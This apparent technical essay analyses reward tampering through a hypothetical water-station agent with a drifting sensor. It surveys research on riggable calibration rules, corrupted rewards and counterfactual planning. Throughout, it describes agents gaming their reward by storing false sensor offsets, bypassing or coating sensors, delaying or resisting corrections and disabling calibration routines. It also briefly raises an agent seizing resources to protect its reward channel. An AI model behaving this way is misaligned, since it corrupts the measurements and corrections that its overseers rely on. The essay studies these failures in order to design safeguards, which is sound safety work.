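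Learning becomes possible again when the agent can find out about a state's reward from somewhere else. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person what showering is worth. Suppose at most q of the states where the agent might make such observations are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proved that average regret falls to zero over time if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe;
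- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If one observer may be corrupt, three are enough, because at least two of them report the true reward.

At the station, a physical reference corresponds to a safe state, and redundant sensors correspond to the majority vote. The vote depends on the cap q. Everitt and colleagues consider a cap natural for sensor faults, because a fault in one place need not affect observations made elsewhere. But a fouled sensor stays fouled whatever the agent does. If all three sensors share the same film, q is 3, and the vote would need at least seven sensors, four of them clean. Everitt and colleagues also point out that, without such assumptions, an agent cannot tell a world where no state is corrupt from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way, as happens with shared drift.

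When cross-checking is impossible, they suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. In a small grid world with one corrupt tile, an ordinary learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.01, while quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. This worked because corrupt tiles were rare, whereas false calibrations are not rare at the station. If any offset from 0 to 7 is allowed, four-sevenths of the range gives more reward than the correct value of 3, and a high threshold would leave the agent only false offsets to pick from.

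### Mistaking the reward for what it stands for

In the shower example, the robot lacks the data to tell which rewards are genuine. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can also go wrong when its data are plentiful. Their idealised agent must learn its goal from its observations, and they find that it can never distinguish a message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because they are pleased with the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they were pleased because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this.

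The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a plainer version. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera passes this number to the agent as its reward. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera records. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the first explanation and maximises the number the camera records.

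At the station, the reward could depend on the pollution itself or on the agent's estimate of it. Ordinary calibration tests these two explanations. When the agent honestly raises the stored offset by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.1 even though the water hasn't changed. The argument in The Conversation requires that an agent can run its experiment without risking much reward, and a self-calibrating agent does so every time it calibrates.

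Two other assumptions are more open to question. One is that the agent has no strong built-in belief about what its reward refers to. Designers could try to build in such a belief, for instance that only the water counts. That would answer Cohen and colleagues' point about the goal, but the agent would still have to measure the water, and its readings would still be consistent with any offset.

The argument also applies only to an agent that deliberately works out where its reward comes from and pursues that reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that reward shapes an agent's habits during training and need not become its aim. An agent without that aim might never draw the conclusion about the camera, though training could still have given it a habit of calibrating in its own favour.

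Cohen and colleagues are concerned with far more powerful agents than the one at the station. The article in The Conversation argues that such an agent would take all available energy to protect its camera, leaving none for people. That conclusion requires an agent able to overpower humanity, whereas the station's agent only needs permission to change one stored number.

### How far knowledge of ageing helps

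Real sensors don't drift in arbitrary ways, which is the best reply to both arguments. The no-free-lunch theorem allows every possible corruption function, including many that no fouled sensor could produce. Everitt and colleagues considered and rejected the assumption that the observed reward is never off by more than some small ε, because none of their examples satisfied it. The assumption is more reasonable for slow drift. Under it, an agent that picks the option with the highest observed reward loses at most 2ε of true reward per step, since the chosen option can look better than it is by ε and the best one worse by ε. But ε has to cover the whole error c − b, so the assumption holds only if something also limits the stored offset.

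If tests on similar sensors show that fouling adds between 0.05 and 0.15 mg/L a year, the offset after 30 years must be between 1.5 and 4.5 mg/L. That rules out the first and third histories in the table and lowers the agent's maximum gain over honest calibration from 4 to 1.5 a day. The agent can still store an offset of 4.5 mg/L and earn 7.5 a day without contradicting the readings or the ageing data.

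The range of true values consistent with a reading also widens with time. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues note that engineers can often put an upper bound on gain drift. Suppose an electrochemical sensor has no offset and its gain can only fall, by at most 5 per cent a year. A reading of 5 then means a true value between 5 and 5.3 after one year, between 5 and 8.4 after ten, and between 5 and about 23 after thirty.

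Better models of ageing can slow this growth. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes a method that predicts how a sensor's response coefficients change and uses the prediction's uncertainty to schedule the next calibration. The paper describes drift as non-linear and unpredictable, and its method still depends on future calibrations.

Knowing that pollution cannot be negative can also help, because it means that, apart from noise, the offset on any day cannot exceed that day's reading. If the reading fell to 3.2 on one clean day in the thirtieth year, the offset was at most 3.2 that day, and slow fouling could not raise it to 7 by the end of the year.

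The agent can also learn from its own actions. Suppose each dose of chemical removes the same unknown fraction of the remaining pollution, and two doses take the reading from 7 mg/L to 5 and then to 4. The second drop is half the first, so each dose removes half the remaining pollution. The first dose removed 2 mg/L, so the pollution was 4 mg/L and the offset is 3 mg/L, which is correct.

This calculation is correct only if the chemical works on all of the pollution. If 1 of the 4 mg/L resists treatment, the readings are 7, 5.5 and 4.75. The drops still halve, but the calculation counts the resistant part as offset and gives an offset of 4 instead of 3. The agent's reward rises to 7, and the agent cannot detect the error from the three readings. An agent that can choose when to dose, or which pollutants to dose for, can also influence the answer. Theorists call a learning rule riggable when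 an agent can shift the rule's expected result in this way.

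## Calibration rules whose result the agent cannot steer

To prevent such rigging, designers need a calibration rule whose result doesn't depend on the agent's choices. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions such a rule must meet. They studied agents that learn their reward function, for example from people's answers, while acting to maximise it.

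In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking. The choice of parent then determines the career, so a reward-maximising child asks the mother.

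### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable rules

A learning rule takes everything the agent has done and observed and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. Partway through, the agent can work out which reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over everything it might still observe:

E[R | h, π]

Here h is the history so far, π is the agent's policy (its plan for choosing actions) and R is the reward function it finally learns. Armstrong and colleagues call the rule unriggable if, after every history, this average is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

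An uninfluenceable rule satisfies a stricter condition. The reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, and the agent's observations serve only to find out those facts. Formally, there must be a fixed table η that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

with the sum running over all environments. The last factor is ordinary Bayesian updating about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable rule is also unriggable, because an agent cannot change what it should expect, on average, to discover about a settled fact. Everitt and colleagues use the word "uninfluenceable" for the weaker condition on averages, so the term means different things in the two papers.

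The child's rule of adopting the first answer can fall under any of these definitions, depending on what the child believes. The rule is riggable if the child knows that the parents disagree. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the rule is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child still influences the outcome whenever the parents would have disagreed. If the parents are certain to agree, the rule is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

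### Choosing between two reference solutions

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss calibration, so applying their definitions to the station extends their work. Each stored offset c gives the station's agent a different reward function, 10 − y + c, so learning the offset means learning the reward function. As long as the estimated pollution stays above zero, averaging two of these functions gives the function for the average offset. The rule is therefore unriggable if E[c | h, π], the offset the agent should expect to store, is the same for every policy.

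Suppose the station has two bottles of reference solution, and the agent may choose which to use. Reference A implies an offset of 0.3 mg/L and reference B implies 0.5. If the agent knows both values, the rule is riggable, and choosing B over A gains it 0.2 reward a day. Keeping the best of five noisy calibration runs is also riggable, because choosing five runs over one raises the offset the agent expects to store by 0.058.

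Now suppose the agent knows only that each bottle is equally likely to imply an offset of 0.3 or 0.5, independently of the other, and must keep the first result it gets. It should expect 0.4 from either bottle, so the rule is unriggable. But if A would in fact give 0.3 and B 0.5, the rule is influenceable, because the stored offset depends on which bottle the agent opens and is not determined by facts about the bottles alone.

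Designers can make the rule uninfluenceable by setting a fixed schedule. On the first day of every month, the agent tests the sensor in both solutions, and the software stores the mean of the two results.

| Rule | Expected offset, A first | Expected offset, B first | Does the agent's choice affect the result? | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one bottle, knowing both values | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes | Riggable |
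| Choose one bottle, knowing neither value | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Use both on a fixed schedule, with equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Uninfluenceable |

A rule the agent cannot influence can still be wrong. If A is the accurate reference, the fixed schedule stores an offset that is 0.1 too high, and the agent receives 0.1 more reward a day than it should. The schedule only prevents the agent from making that error larger.

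Giving the agent even a small new ability can also make a rule riggable. If the agent may test both unknown bottles and keep the result it prefers, it gets 0.5 three times out of four, which raises the expected offset from 0.4 to 0.45. Even the fixed schedule fails if the agent can leave bottle B uncapped, because evaporation raises the offset that B implies, and the stored offset rises by half as much. The article *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a similar case, in which a forum bot earns reward for admitting users who know a password. The bot cannot rig the check if it can only send a message asking for the password, but if it can send any message, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and let them in.

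### Corrections that nobody can predict

Under an unriggable rule, the expected offset is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. To see why, suppose the agent expects to store 0.4 but knows that a certain comparison would raise this to 0.45 on average. A policy that includes the comparison would have a higher expected offset than one that leaves it out, so the rule would be riggable. Under an unriggable rule, therefore, no action can predictably raise or lower the estimate. Opening an unknown bottle moves the estimate by 0.1, but the agent can't tell in advance whether it will move up or down.

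The agent can still decide how much it learns. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion article to the paper, illustrates this with a coin that determines an agent's reward function. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of its reward function, and if it doesn't look, it stays evenly split between two. Averaged over heads and tails, its beliefs are the same in both cases. If the agent can set the coin to heads instead of looking, it can also choose that average.

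For a drifting sensor, the agent's successive estimates of the offset on a fixed date form a martingale. The stored offset does not, because it should rise by about 0.1 a year at the station. But if the agent forecasts in year 1 that the offset will be 1.0 in year 10, its later forecasts for year 10 should show no predictable trend, and an auditor can test for one.

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to repair a riggable rule by subtracting the predictable difference between the agent's choice and a default. Suppose the designers choose A as the default, and the agent expects A to give 0.3 and B to give 0.5. If the agent uses B, the software subtracts 0.2 from the result. It stores 0.3 if B gives 0.5 as expected, and 0.32 if B gives 0.52, so only the unexpected 0.02 changes the stored value.

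This repair can store values that neither bottle ever implies. Suppose A always implies 0.3 and B is equally likely to imply 0.3 or 0.5. B's expected result is 0.4, which is 0.1 above A's, so the software subtracts 0.1 from B's result and stores either 0.2 or 0.4. The repair also needs an honest forecast of what each reference will show. An agent that supplies its own forecasts could understate B's expected result and keep part of the gain.

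### Why a constant average is not enough

Riggable rules can make an agent give up reward. In the parents example, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 after the penalty and would get only 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the father would be better under either career's reward function. At the station, the agent would use reference B even if the electricity this required reduced its reward by 0.1 a day, because the higher offset adds 0.2.

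The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable rule never makes this kind of sacrifice: it never chooses a policy when another would certainly do better by every reward function it might learn. For an offset error, an unriggable rule also removes the reward for steering the calibration, because the agent's expected reward is 10 − E[y] + E[c] and no policy can change E[c].

The calibration can still be useless. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a person to choose its reward function or pick one at random. If the person is equally likely to choose either function, picking at random leaves the average reward function unchanged, so a rule that accepts both methods is unriggable. Similarly, the station's agent could save itself the work of measuring by leaving the bottles unopened and tossing a coin to choose between 0.3 and 0.5. The expected offset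 would still be 0.4.

In other cases the agent can gain reward even though the average is constant. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides whether it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can invert its reward function without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent inverts, so the rule is unriggable. But after inverting, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

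A sensor whose gain depends on temperature has the same weakness. Suppose the software multiplies each reading by a correction factor, and the water is equally likely to be warm or cold. In warm water the sensor reads 6 and the correct factor is 1.2. In cold water it reads 4 and the correct factor is 0.8. The agent can swap the two factors before it knows the temperature.

| | Correct factors | Swapped factors |
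|---|---|---|
| Estimated pollution in warm water | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Estimated pollution in cold water | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Average factor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average daily reward | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The swap gains 0.4 reward a day by applying the small factor to the large reading, and an auditor who checked only the average factor would find nothing wrong. Unriggability constrains the average correction, but the agent can still choose which correction each reading gets.

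### When unriggable rules are equivalent to uninfluenceable ones

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse that seems at first to close this gap. For every unriggable rule, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments always suffices. A deterministic environment responds to each sequence of actions in a fixed way, so the agent is uncertain only about which environment it is in. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) had already shown that any partly observable environment can take this form for a finite number of turns without the agent being able to tell the difference.

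The equivalent rule need not be a sensible one. Take the two unknown bottles again, and let A and B stand for the offsets they imply. The agent keeps the first result, which is influenceable. The uninfluenceable counterpart has a target offset of

A + B − 0.4

An agent that has opened only A expects B to be 0.4, so it expects the target to equal A, as under the original rule. But when both bottles imply 0.5, the target is 0.6, which neither bottle supports.

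The theorem doesn't make the chess agent safe either. The chess rule and its uninfluenceable counterpart have the same expected reward functions, so they have the same optimal behaviour, and an agent using the counterpart inverts its reward too. This is possible because the larger set of environments includes worlds where the coin would have landed differently if the agent had inverted its reward. With a real coin, designers would rule those worlds out, and the chess rule would then be influenceable. For a calibration rule to be uninfluenceable in a useful sense, designers have to name the physical facts that determine the offset, such as the strength of a sealed solution.

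### Calibrating as a fixed policy would have done

Any learning rule can become uninfluenceable if the agent uses the result that the rule would have given under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its note is no evidence of what the other person would have written.

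For calibration, designers would choose a harmless fixed policy, such as testing the sensor in reference A on the first day of each month. The agent then works out its offset in three steps:

1. It uses everything it has observed to estimate how likely each possible environment is.
2. For each environment, it predicts which offset the fixed policy would have led it to store.
3. It averages these offsets, weighted by the probabilities from the first step.

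If the agent knows that bottle A implies an offset of 0.3 and bottle B implies 0.5, it uses 0.3 whichever bottle it opens. If it doesn't know what A implies and finds that B implies 0.5, that result matters only as evidence about A. When the bottles are independent, the result provides no such evidence, and the expected offset stays at 0.4. Writing a false number into memory doesn't change the offset, because the fixed policy would not have written it.

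The fixed policy can't be inaction here, although it is in the envelope example. If the agent were switched off, nobody would calibrate the station's sensor, and the counterfactual offset would be zero for all 30 years.

### Experiments with a child, two parents and a fixed policy

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies directly above the agent's starting square and a stethoscope lies directly below it. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and it then adopts the parent's answer. Until it asks, its reward is an equal mix of the two functions.

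A standard agent used this rule directly. A counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received if it had walked straight to the mother, whose answer Armstrong and colleagues treated as correct. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

| Parents' answers | Property of the standard rule | What the standard agent does | Its observed reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
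|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

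When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking, because money is worth 5 to it while it is uncertain and would be worth nothing once it asked. An agent that expects an honest calibration to lower its reward has the same reason to delay the calibration. When the mother would say "banker", the agent makes the opposite mistake and takes four extra turns to get an answer it already knows, because the rule gives it the banker's function only after it has asked.

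The third case is most like the two unknown bottles. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, which saves two turns, but it earns the wrong reward whenever the parents disagree. At a station, an agent might similarly prefer whichever reference is easiest to use.

These experiments confirm that the problems appear in agents that learn by trial and error, but they are weak evidence for the remedy. The mother's answer was correct by definition, and the counterfactual agent's fixed policy was to ask the mother, so that policy could not have been a bad choice. The agent also knew from the start how likely each combination of answers was. An agent at a real station would have to estimate these probabilities, and its designers could choose a poor reference for the fixed policy.

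### The price of counterfactual calibration

No one observes what the fixed policy would have produced, so the agent needs a causal model to predict it. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the agent can learn the relevant causal mechanisms, and those mechanisms are stable and work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. They add that the prediction can require a lot of computation.

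Good data alone may not determine the prediction. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show that many causal models can fit the same observations and experiments but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. In one of their examples, a system moves from state 0 to state 1, and they ask how likely it would have been to reach state 2 had it started in state 1. The ordinary probability of that move is 0.6, but the counterfactual probability ranges from 0 to 1 across all the causal models that fit the data. The popular Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Two extra assumptions about how outcomes carry over to the imagined case bring the counterfactual probability to exactly 0.6.

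A reward-seeking agent could exploit that freedom. If several models fit the station's records, the agent could pick the one in which the fixed policy stores the highest offset. Designers would therefore have to choose the model themselves or assign the learning to a part of the system that gains nothing from the result. A method from Lally and colleagues helps somewhat by calculating the range of answers across all compatible models and choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward. But a very wide range would still give the agent little guidance.

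Everitt and colleagues describe another approach, direct learning, which uses no imagined policy. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses all its data as evidence about it. At the station, it would treat the sensor's true offset the same way. It would give a bottle known to have evaporated no more weight than warranted, and it could not discard four runs out of five. But designers have to specify how the data relate to the truth, because the agent never observes the truth and so cannot learn that relation. The station's readings are consistent with any split between pollution and offset, so a mistake in that specification could persist for decades.

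Both approaches leave the agent with a reason to gather information, and it may do so harmfully. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn what the user wants. An agent that needs an accurate calibration to plan its doses might use up the reference solution in the first year, or release untreated water to see how the sensor responds.

Counterfactual calibration can also ignore a real fault. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may disregard an actual update to its reward function if the fixed policy would not have led to it. This is a serious weakness for a sensor, because the correct offset depends on what actually happened to the sensor. Suppose the agent doses more heavily than the fixed policy would, and in year 12 the extra chemical coats the sensor and adds 1 mg/L to its offset. The true offset is then 2.2 mg/L, but under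 the fixed policy it would have been 1.2 mg/L. The agent stores 1.2, so it estimates the pollution at 5 mg/L when it is 4 and keeps dosing too heavily.

Other faults may exist in both worlds, but the fixed policy would never find them. If it tests the sensor only at 5 mg/L, it misses a fault that affects readings below 2 mg/L. An agent that discovers the fault by other means cannot include it in the calibration. Designers could restart the imagined policy each month from the sensor's present condition, which would catch the damage from the coating. But the agent's earlier actions, such as leaving a bottle uncapped, would then affect the result.

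Similar trade-offs arise when a person's preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives for an AI system that can influence what its user wants. One scores the system by the preferences the user would have had if the system had done nothing. That objective gives up any improvement beyond the natural course of events, and it can still reward influence. All eight either risked undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical. Sensors are easier in one respect, because a true offset exists even when nobody knows it, whereas people may disagree about which of their past and future preferences should count.

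Even a perfect rule for choosing the offset can't prevent an agent from causing false readings in other ways. A reader of *learning and manipulating learning* objected that an agent rewarded for its teacher's smiles could still drug the teacher even if its reward function were completely fixed. Similarly, the station's agent could leave the offset alone and pipe clean water past the sensor, which is also input tampering.

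Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning rule will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, so designers have to settle the details in advance. This is less of a drawback at an unstaffed station, where nobody is present to make changes anyway. Following a fixed schedule is the simplest way to find out what it would have produced, and requires no causal model as long as the references last. The agent has to estimate that result only when it must depart from the schedule, for instance after a reference bottle breaks. Designers who do not trust the agent's causal model to make this estimate can have it judge its plans by the calibration it already has.

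## Judging plans by the calibration now in force

When an agent compares plans, it imagines where each one leads and adds up the reward along the way. On day k, the station's agent could total its future reward in either of two ways:

Σ (10 − yₜ + cₜ) or Σ (10 − yₜ + cₖ)

with the sums running over all future days t. The left-hand total scores each day with the offset the agent will have stored by then. The right-hand total scores every day with the offset it has stored now. Everitt and colleagues call the right-hand method current-reward-function optimisation, and they credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

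Suppose the agent has correctly stored an offset of 3. A plan to store 7 instead gains 4 a day under the left-hand total but nothing under the right-hand total, which doesn't include future offsets. A plan that removes 1 mg/L of pollution gains 1 a day under both because it lowers the reading itself.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a more extreme case. An agent makes paperclips, and people can send it better reward functions through an input terminal. In a time step, it can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a reward function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step. An ordinary planner uses the terminal, while a planner that scores all future steps with its current reward function makes paperclips. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gets a similar effect by giving the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the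 action out, so any change the agent makes comes too late to affect that reward.

Holding the stored offset constant doesn't stop the agent from changing the sensor, however. The right-hand total still depends on the raw reading, which includes the true offset b. If the agent cleans off 30 years of fouling, b falls from 3 to 0 and the reading from 7 to 4. Scored with the old stored offset of 3, the water now seems to contain 1 mg/L, and the reward rises from 6 to 9. Cleaning a sensor is good maintenance, but the agent would gain just as much by coating the sensor with something that lowers its readings by the same amount. Holtman likewise points out that an agent whose reward comes from a paperclip counter can tamper with the counter.

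### Resisting a correction and neglecting it

An agent that always plans with its present reward function changes its goal whenever that function changes. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting behaviour time-inconsistent and distinguish two ways of handling it. A "TI-considering" agent predicts how changes to its reward function will alter its later actions. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would follow its present reward function forever. For calibration, this report calls them the correction-aware agent and the correction-ignoring agent.

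With the station's simple reward, they behave alike. Today's offset adds the same amount to every plan's score, so a correction never changes which plan is best as long as the estimate stays above zero. They behave differently when a decision depends on the offset. Suppose the designers subtract 3 from the reward on any day when the estimated pollution is above a limit of 5 mg/L. The agent can add a chemical that removes 2 mg/L, but doing so incurs a deduction of 2.5 from the reward. After 30 years without a correction, the sensor reads 7 mg/L when the true pollution is 4 mg/L, and the stored offset is still 0.

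| Offset stored from now on | What the agent will do | Daily score using the old offset, 0 | Daily score using the correct offset, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add the chemical | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | Add nothing | 0 | 6 |

The correction-aware agent foresees that it will stop adding the chemical once it stores the new offset of 3. By the old offset, stopping would leave the water above the limit and cost 2.5 a day, so the agent resists the correction. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the extreme form of this problem, in which an agent removes its own ability to learn so that its later goals match its present ones. At the station, that would mean disabling the calibration routine.

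This resistance comes from a property that designers often want. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that self-modification is harmless only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals. They wanted to stop agents from swapping their goals for easier ones, but a goal that contains a sensor offset has to change as the sensor drifts.

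Regular calibration avoids most of the conflict. If the agent corrects its offset every year, each correction moves the estimate from 4.1 back to 4.0, and the agent adds no chemical at either value. The estimate passes 5 and gives the agent a reason to resist only after ten years without a correction, so the agent is most likely to resist when a correction is long overdue.

The correction-ignoring agent expects to keep adding the chemical regardless of the offset it stores, so it scores both options at 2.5 and has no preference. Even a small penalty for calibrating, such as 0.1 in reward, makes the agent skip the calibration, and it will skip the next one for the same reason. After 30 years its offset is as wrong as if it had resisted every correction.

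Research on shutdown buttons has found the same weakness. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a slight advantage or disadvantage can tip an agent made indifferent to its button either way, and that the agent might reuse the button's parts for something else. Holtman suggests keeping the input terminal far from the agent's factory and giving the agent spare parts that are easier to obtain. The station's designers could likewise make sure that the agent never needs its calibration pump for other work. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a safety measure that breaks. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for more than indifference. Their requirements, as restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), include that a safe agent should tend to repair its safety measures.

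Calibrating the sensor on a schedule that the agent doesn't control, such as monthly by separate software, solves the problem of neglect. The correction-ignoring agent accepts each new offset and plans with it, but it still can't prepare for a correction it expects. In year 29 it might build a costly treatment tank for pollution that the next calibration will show isn't there. The correction-aware agent would anticipate that calibration but might try to stop it.

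Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two types depends on which matters more, protecting the reward function from accidents or letting people change it. At the station, a correction-aware agent would have a reason to protect a good offset from a memory fault, but it would have the same reason to protect a bad one. Designers may also get one type without choosing it, because some versions of SARSA, a common learning algorithm, may naturally produce correction-aware agents, while Q-learning may produce correction-ignoring ones.

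### Do the assumptions hold for a stored offset?

Everitt and colleagues prove that a correction-aware agent's only possible reason to influence its future reward function is to preserve it, and that a correction-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. They also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. The result for correction-aware agents has a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Applying these results to the station means treating the stored offset as part of the reward function and the raw reading as its input.

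Privacy fails if other equipment uses the same offset. Suppose a separate pump treats each day's water whenever the estimate is above 5 mg/L, removing 2 mg/L without reducing the agent's reward. With the correct offset of 3, the estimate is 4 and the pump stays off. If the agent stores 1 instead, the estimate is 6 and the pump runs. The pollution falls to 2 mg/L, and the agent, still scoring its plan with an offset of 3, expects a reward of 8 instead of 6. It gains by storing an offset that is too low, whereas the usual temptation is to store one that is too high. The designers could prevent this by giving the pump its own copy of the offset that the agent can't change.

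The assumption about later versions of the reward function holds only if the planner predicts raw readings. Many designers would have it predict the corrected estimate, which is more useful. But the estimate on a future day already includes that day's offset, so a planner that predicts it again uses the left-hand total and gains by storing 7. A bonus for completing calibrations would also violate the assumption.

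A correction necessarily carries information about the world, because that is its purpose. When the agent learns that the offset is 3, it also learns that the water contains 4 mg/L, not 7. This gives a correction-aware agent a reason to calibrate, but it can still run the comparison, use the result to predict what its chemicals will do, and leave the old offset in its reward function. The correction-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see later versions of its reward function. If it learns the result of a calibration only through the stored offset, it places no value on that information, which makes neglect more likely.

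### A learning algorithm that screens its own experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a working version of the idea. To check a new experience, their agent simulates training with it and without it. The agent scores both policies with its present estimate of long-term reward, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. To save time, the agent usually checks only experiences whose reward differs from what it predicted.

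They tested this on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Two of the robots had faulty sensors. One received a false bonus when hard impacts at speed overloaded its motion sensor, and the other received one when its optical sensor failed. Ordinary learning algorithms exploited such flaws. The screened agents did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward, although training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

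In one grid world, Opryshko and colleagues also tried discarding every experience with a surprising reward. That version never reached the best performance because it also discarded useful surprises. A station that rejected every unexpectedly large correction would have the same problem.

The method needs initial training on data free of cheating. Without it, the screened agent did no better than an ordinary one, and Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. They prove that if the evaluator's error is at most ε, the agent never accepts an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε. At the station, an offset that is 3 too low puts the evaluator off by 3 a day, so the guarantee would allow a loss of 6 a day. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a constant error largely cancels when the agent compares two policies.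 The robots' sensors also failed only when the robots moved in particular ways, whereas a drifting sensor gives false readings whatever the agent does.

In another of the grid worlds, an agent waters tomatoes and can step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Screening worked there only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. An agent that judges plans by how things will look needs another safeguard against plans that change only appearances.

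### Rewarding the estimated state of the water

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed such a protection. The agent first learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then computes its reward from the state of that model. Everitt and colleagues call this belief-based reward. At the station, the simplest version would be

reward = 10 − E[x | h]

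where h is the full history of actions, readings and calibrations, and E[x | h] is the pollution the agent expects given that history. The history includes the agent's own interference. If the agent pipes clean water past its sensor, it knows why the reading fell and doesn't conclude that the treated water is cleaner.

The table compares the two methods for an agent with an accurate model, starting from a true pollution level of 4 mg/L and a correct stored offset of 3.

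| Action | Reading | Reward using the present offset | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Store an offset of 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Clean the sensor | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Pipe clean water past the sensor | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Remove 1 mg/L of pollution | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples. In one, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it predicts the switch correctly, and it can overwrite its own observations. An agent that watches the switch is right three times out of four and guesses the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so the agent has a reason to leave its observations intact.

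Belief-based reward also makes agents less likely to resist calibration, because a comparison with a reference now gives them evidence about the water without changing their goal. For example, an agent at the station with the 5 mg/L limit might think the true pollution is equally likely to be 7 or 4. If it always adds the chemical, it expects a reward of (2.5 + 5.5)/2 = 4 a day. If it never does, it expects (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If it calibrates first and then chooses, it expects (2.5 + 6)/2 = 4.25. This is 0.25 a day more than it expects from always adding the chemical, so it has no reason to block calibration.

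That value disappears when no decision depends on the result. Hibbard's agent earns reward directly for accurate predictions, but the station's agent doesn't. If it would add the same chemicals whatever the calibration showed, its expected reward is the same whether it knows the pollution to within 0.1 mg/L or 2 mg/L. It could then neglect its sensor, as the correction-ignoring agent does.

The reward must also depend on the state of the water. Everitt and Hutter prove a version of Hibbard's argument for goals that depend only on the world outside the agent's sensors. A goal of receiving high reported reward is also, in a sense, a goal about the world, but an agent with that goal would still falsify its reports. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If a software update swapped the order in which the model lists pollution and offset, a reward function that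 reads the first number would start rewarding a low offset.

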